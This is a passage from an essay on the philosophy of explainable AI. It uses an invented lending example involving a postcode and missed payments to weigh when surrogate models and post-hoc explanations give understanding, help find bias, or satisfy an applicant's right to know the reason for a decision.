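Even for the first purpose, the omission is safe only in some cases. If the lender refused everyone with 33 points or more, the surrogate would predict a refusal for anyone with a missed payment, wherever they lived. Postcode would then seem never to decide a case, even though people with a missed payment would be refused in the postcode and accepted elsewhere. If the postcode also lowered the score by 20 points for people with no missed payments, the two effects would cancel and the surrogate would give postcode a weight of zero. The elimination rule would then fail, because removing the postcode would still change the refused applicant's decision. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, warns that linear surrogates can miss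 features whose contribution only becomes clear in combination with others.

Rudin would probably say that this lender should just publish the four-line table, and she would be right in this case. Fleisher could reply that, for a network with thousands of interactions, the surrogate still conveys a real pattern, which is that living in the postcode can turn an acceptance into a refusal. Sullivan's approach fits the example best, because the same surrogate is a good idealisation for some of these questions and a deceptive one for others. The example also shows that the map rule is too weak, because the surrogate matches every decision at the original threshold and still gets three of the five questions wrong.

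### Are the errors known?

Physicists can calculate how wrong the ideal gas law is, so an engineer can look up the error before deciding whether it matters. The van der Waals equation adds corrections for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. Compared with that equation, the ideal law overstates the pressure of one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C by about 0.4% in a 25-litre container and by about 25% in a half-litre one.

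Explanation methods rarely come with such a guide, and errors measured on one model may not apply to another. For example, the standard way of drawing patches was far more misleading about ProtoTree than about ProtoPNet. The gas law works for many gases because dilute gases behave alike, but two networks trained for the same task can use different cues.

Fleisher answers such doubts by pointing out that scientists, too, can understand bat evolution or the climate only through imperfect models, which they judge by predictive accuracy. He admits that many current explanations may not meet that standard, partly because LIME and SHAP often disagree about the same decision.

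A network is easier to study than the climate in one respect, because its owner can run it on as many new inputs as she likes. She could compare a surrogate with the network on thousands of applications and record where they differ. That would give her a guide to the surrogate's errors about this network's outputs, but not about its internal computation or about other networks. The analogy with science shows that a false explanation can give understanding, but whether a particular one does depends on checks that users of heatmaps rarely make.

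As another remedy, Sullivan suggests using several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. This might suit engineers who audit a model, but it would require a rule for weighing methods that conflict, and several explanations at once can confuse ordinary users.

### Understanding of what?

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that explanations can give doctors functional understanding of a system without reproducing its reasoning. Functional understanding is roughly the ability to predict how the system's outputs change with its inputs. They point out that doctors already rely on colleagues whose explanations don't match how they reached their judgements. They also cite a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with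 heatmaps than with the system's output alone. This is evidence that the heatmaps were useful, but the radiologists could have improved without understanding the system any better. They accept that such explanations may not reliably reveal spurious cues.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) draws a similar view from constructive empiricism, a position in the philosophy of science. Constructive empiricists hold that scientists can accept a theory because it predicts what they observe, without believing its claims about things they can't observe. Researchers could likewise use an explanation to predict and control a model without claiming that it describes the model's real concepts, and this is often enough to find a bias.

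*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) shows that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model describes only the model. It can suggest how a disease might work, but not establish how it does work, because a model can predict outcomes from correlations that have nothing to do with the mechanism. This argument concerns scientists who want to learn about the world, whereas a person looking for bias wants to learn about the model. If an explanation reveals that a pneumonia network depends on signs of the hospital, she has found the kind of bias she was looking for, even though she has learned nothing about pneumonia.

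### What an applicant may demand

A developer can work with explanations that are only probably right, because she sees many decisions, can test any suspicion on the model, and loses little if a suspicion is false. Sullivan therefore thinks the probability rule may be good enough for finding faults, while people subject to a decision may want its actual reason rather than the most probable one.

Fleisher makes the same demand, despite his defence of idealisation. If a lender tells an applicant that her income was too low, income must have driven the decision, or the lender has not respected her right to an explanation. Babic and Cohen (2023) call the usual explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design". Price (2025) reviews their article in *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations* and concludes that people need to understand why a decision was reached where procedural justice is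 at stake. He is more willing to give up understanding for better performance in other areas, including much of medicine.

Hatherley and colleagues use an example to show how a false reason can cause practical harm. A manager says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money, but he really fears what it would do to his own job. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject it, but finding the money would not change his mind. An applicant who pays off a debt because of a false explanation is in the same position as someone who finds the money for that proposal.

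Useful advice can also differ from the reason for a decision. Advice has to name something the applicant can change, so it can't name her race or sex even if that mattered most, and Sullivan warns that it can therefore hide a bias. Advice also has to be right about both the world and the model. Moving to another postcode would lower the invented applicant's score if nothing else changed, but it would be bad advice if the move cost so much that she missed more payments.

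*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that a reason explanation assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and that black-box models don't meet this condition. An attribution may describe what caused a score, but the lender still has to justify using that factor.

Even a true reason may not be enough for understanding. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant only that she missed a payment. This is correct, since she would have scored 20 without the missed payment. But someone in another postcode with the same missed payment scored 30 and got the loan. To learn that her postcode mattered, she needs the lender to rerun her application with only the postcode changed and tell her the result. The lender can do this without a surrogate.
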